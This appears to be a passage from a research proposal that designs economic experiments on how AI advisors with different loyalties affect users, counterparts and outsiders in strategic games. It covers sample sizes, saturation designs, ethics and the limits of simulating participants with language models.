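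Every game needs real money at stake, because being generous with imaginary money costs nothing. The researchers could pay everyone for the final game and for one of the first three, picked at random.

The experimenters would also pay participants to predict what others would do, which would help show whether advice changes what users want or what they expect. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) used a simple method in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. After choosing, each participant guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, and earned $3 if the guess was within five percentage points of the truth. Participants didn't know about this question when they chose, so it couldn't influence their choices.

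In the public goods game, it would help to ask players how much they would give at each average contribution the others might make. Atella-Suri and Kube did this and found that most people gave more when others gave more, whether or not their group members might use AI. But those whose group members might use AI raised their contributions less as others gave more. Recording only the average contribution would not reveal this difference.

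### Varying how many players have an advisor

If the researchers gave an advisor to only one player in each group of three and compared her payoff with the other two players', the comparison would be misleading. Suppose players without advice give 5 points in the last round, and a loyal advisor persuades one player to give nothing. She gains 1.7 points and each of the others loses 3.3, so she earns 5 points more than they do. The advice looks very valuable, even though it lowered the group's average payoff by 1.7 points.

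To avoid this mistake, the researchers need some groups in which nobody has an advisor, and they need to vary the share of advised players in the others. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) studies experiments of this kind, called randomized saturation designs. The researchers first randomly choose what share of each group to treat, then randomly choose which members. They can then compare treated groups with untreated ones to estimate, at each share, the effect on the treated members, the effect on the other members, and the average effect on the whole group.

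Baird and colleagues call a treatment's effects diversionary if some of the gains to treated people come from losses to others in their group. Their example is job training where the number of jobs is fixed. The trainees find more work, but only by taking jobs others would have had, so the average effect is zero. The loyal advice in the example above does worse, because its average effect is negative.

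One, two or all three members of an advised group would have the advisor. In the bargain and the auction, players with decisions to make would get advisors first, so the outsider or the seller would have one only if all three members did. The groups with one user would show whether unadvised players exploit a user whose advisor gives weight to the other players' interests. If the user gives 10 points while the others keep theirs, she ends the round with 6.7 points and they end it with 16.7 each.

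Groups of three are too small to test what happens when a common advisor has a small share of a large market. Sessions of 20 people, randomly matched to play the running dilemma, could test this. Baird and colleagues give a formula for the two shares that best reveal how the effects change as more people are treated. If the correlation between outcomes in the same session is 0.1, the best shares are about 14% and 86%, or roughly 3 and 17 people out of 20. The policy advisor should start recommending cooperation at a share between a quarter and two fifths, so one session would be below that threshold and the other above it.

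### How many people the experiment needs

The final game provides a good basis for the calculation, because Charness and colleagues tested the same payoffs with real dollars. Their study is the source of the 50.6% cooperation rate that Aharon and colleagues cite. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise of ten percentage points, to 60.6%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the advice has no effect. The number of people needed in each condition is

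(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two cooperation rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.4887 / 0.01, or about 383. A fall of ten points takes about 385.

The formula treats every participant as independent, but people who have just played three games together will have had similar experiences. If the correlation between choices within a group is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.2. Each condition then needs about 460 people, or 154 groups. With a correlation of 0.3, each condition needs about 613 people.

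Charness and colleagues varied what each player earned when both cooperated, and found cooperation rates of 23%, 34%, 51% and 60% when this was $3, $4, $5 and $6. An advisor that raised cooperation by ten percentage points would therefore have about the same effect as adding a dollar to the reward for mutual cooperation. Each rate comes from only about 87 people, so the true value of the 51% baseline could easily be anywhere from 40% to 61%. This uncertainty hardly changes how many participants the experiment needs, but it does mean the experiment needs its own unadvised groups.

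A first stage with five conditions, in which either everyone in a group has an advisor or nobody does, would take 2,310 people. Adding groups for each advisor in which only one or two people use it raises the total to 2,002 groups, or 6,006 people. If each person were paid about $11, the average that Charness and colleagues paid, the full experiment would cost about $66,000.

Even then, some comparisons would be less precise. With 154 groups of one user each, the smallest detectable change by Baird and colleagues' formula is about 13 points among the users, because each group has only one, and 11 points among the other members. Having more unadvised groups than any other kind would help, because every estimate of an advisor's effect uses them. Doubling their number lowers the smallest detectable effect in the fully advised groups from 10 points to about 8.7.

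Comparing each of four advisors with no advice also makes a false positive more likely. A strict correction raises the required sample from 460 people per condition to about 654. Differences between two advisors may be smaller still, and detecting a rise of five percentage points takes about 1,870 people per condition. Many existing studies are far smaller. Atella-Suri and Kube planned for 80 people per condition, which they calculated was enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but a ten-point rise in cooperation is only about 0.2 standard deviations.

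### What to measure

The main outcomes are the payoffs of the user, the counterpart and the outsider, which the researchers should report separately as well as in total. The total alone would not show the harm to the seller in the auction. The bidder who values the item most wins it whether both bid half their values or a tenth, so lower bids move money from the seller to the winner without changing the total.

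To measure how often users follow the advice, researchers must subtract how often unadvised players make the same choice. If 70% of users keep their points when advised to, but 55% of unadvised players also keep theirs, the advice has changed 15% of choices. Researchers could also count the lies in the messages, because they know every player's true costs and values.

Finally, the researchers would test whether users endorse the advice once they know its effects. After the final game, they would show half of the participants how each of the four advisors affected users, counterparts and outsiders on average. Every participant would then choose one advisor for herself and one for the rest of her group for another paid round. The researchers would carry out one of the two choices at random, to give participants a reason to take both seriously. If participants choose a loyal advisor for themselves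 and a cooperative one for others, the result would match a finding about self-driving cars, which is that people prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers but want others to ride in cars that minimize total deaths.

### Deception and other ethical problems

Experimental economists generally don't lie to participants, because people who expect to be deceived may stop believing what they are told about the payoffs, which would also spoil later studies. This rule makes biased advice hard to study, since a user who thinks such advice is meant only to help her has been misled.

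Stating each advisor's aim avoids the problem. Earlier results suggest that this wouldn't make the advice useless, because users followed chatbots they knew were biased. To study a hidden weight, a researcher could truthfully tell all participants that the advisors have different aims, without saying which advisor each person has.

Telling participants the truth can require recruiting more of them. Atella-Suri and Kube wanted to tell some people that others in their group might be using AI. To make this true, they recruited 80 more participants who were allowed to use it.

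The proposed experiment also asks an advisor to recommend lies. Players, not researchers, would tell these lies, and the consent form would warn that messages may be untrue. Many language models would refuse to write such messages, so the researchers might have to write them. Some participants would lose money because of advice given to someone else, so the researchers should guarantee everyone a reasonable minimum payment. An ethics board should approve the plan, and the researchers should publish it before they collect any data.

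### Other threats to the results

A participant whose advisor says it cares about others may guess that the researchers hope to see generosity, and act generously to please them. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving the choices neutral names, such as A and B, and by assigning each participant only one advisor. The final game also helps, because participants play it without an advisor to please. These measures don't remove the problem completely, so the researchers should ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

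Small stakes may make generosity look too common. In the experiment by Aharon and colleagues, a player gained only 20 pence by defecting on a cooperator. The gain was $2 in the experiment by Charness and colleagues, which is still tiny compared with the stakes of a salary negotiation. Researchers testing an advisor could randomly select some groups to play for ten times as much.

Time pressure could make any advisor look worse, as it may have done in the chip-trading game. Participants should be able to read the advice and ask about it for as long as they like. Some could also receive the advice the day before.

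Companies can change their models in the middle of a study, but an open-weight model that the researchers run themselves stays the same. If they use a commercial model, they should run all the conditions at the same time, so that any change affects every condition equally, and ask the model a fixed set of test questions every day to detect changes.

The results may also depend on the details of the games. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) varied 14 features of the public goods game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could communicate. It compared each version with punishment to a matching version without it, which showed how much punishment mattered under different conditions. Researchers could vary games in the same way to test advisors.

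### Using language models in place of people

Simulating participants with language models can help researchers decide what to test before they recruit thousands of people. However, recent evidence gives little reason to trust simulated players for the final results.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison based on 156 published studies. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Researchers who simulate players with language models could therefore easily conclude that an advisor changes behaviour when it doesn't. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced only 46–63% of interaction effects, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Several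 of the main questions about advisors concern interactions, such as whether advice works differently when more of the group receives it.

The choice of model can change the results greatly. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 two-player games that people had already played. People cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 40%, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Across the games, Llama's pattern of cooperation had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium, while Qwen's pattern was closer to the equilibrium. Llama's choices looked almost random until the researchers had it reason in steps and filtered out illogical answers. Someone simulating a new experiment wouldn't have human results to show which model or method to trust.

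*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games and concluded that models can't reliably replace human players. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

Newer models aren't necessarily better at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on data from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. The training that turns a base model into an assistant made it worse at predicting people. Shapira and colleagues found the same for games with several rounds. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between the base and assistant versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's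 age, education and other characteristics barely improved its predictions of that person's choices.

Information about how people behave in similar games helps more. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulations on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close to the human results as another human sample would be. In 250 public goods games with new rules and new players, simulated players scored −1 without profiles and 65.5 when each had a profile of how sharply a real player had cut contributions after others behaved badly. In a three-person bargaining game, the best profile raised the score from 40.5 to 77.5. But profiles from a game about requesting money lowered the public goods score to −68, so an experiment with three different games would need separate human data for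 each.

Simulated groups may be useful for choosing which advisors to test. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, 2026) simulated groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, the effects had the same direction as in human groups. Economic models are another cheap way to plan the games. Liang (*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025) notes that these models already predict average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas about as well as flexible machine learning.

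Researchers can also combine human and simulated data, using the human participants' choices to estimate and correct the simulations' errors. Hullman and colleagues explain that this gives valid results under explicit assumptions, whereas treating models as people gives no such guarantee. However, combining the data may only slightly reduce the number of human participants needed. If simulated choices have a correlation of 0.3 with real ones, even an unlimited number of them reduces the human sample by only 9%, from 460 people per condition to about 419.

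Simulation has a further problem here because the experiment studies how people respond to advice from an AI. A simulated user is itself an AI, and the advice may persuade it more than it would persuade a person, especially if the same model simulates the user and writes the advice.

### Which results would count against each view

The loyal advisor fails by its own standard if it doesn't raise the payoff of a user who is the only one in her group to have it. Low payoffs when everyone has it would be less surprising, since its defenders already accept that loyal advisors can't solve a social dilemma. It would be more damaging if users cooperated less with strangers in the final game, or rejected the advisor after seeing what it did to others. Such results would suggest that the advice had led users to choices they didn't stand by.

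Defenders of moral and legal limits should worry if the limits reduce lying but leave counterparts and outsiders just as badly off. This could well happen with the cheap production method and in the last round of the public goods game, where the most profitable choice involves no lying. The limits would then need to cover more than lying and collusion. If the limits cost the user a lot and protect nobody, even limits on only lying and collusion look hard to defend.

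The advisor with a welfare weight depends on users accepting recommendations that they know aren't the most profitable for them. If they mostly ignore its advice, or follow it and lose money to unadvised players, the weight does little good. The advisor would still fail if it produced a high total payoff but its users refused to use it again.

The main test of the policy advisor is whether users cooperate when all three have it and know that they do. In the experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, players largely stopped following advice that gave them a reason to cheat. If that happens here too, users won't earn the higher payoffs that the policy would give them if they all followed it. If users do follow it in the auction, the seller's losses will show how much a successful shared advisor can harm people who don't use it.

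Experiments would not settle all of the disagreement. They can show that under one method of advising, two people gain 10 points and a third loses 20, but not how much her loss should matter to an advisor that works for one of the others. A vote among users can't settle that either, because two bidders might endorse advice that harms the seller. A laboratory also can't reproduce what happens over several years as millions of people, and those who deal with them, get used to having an advisor.
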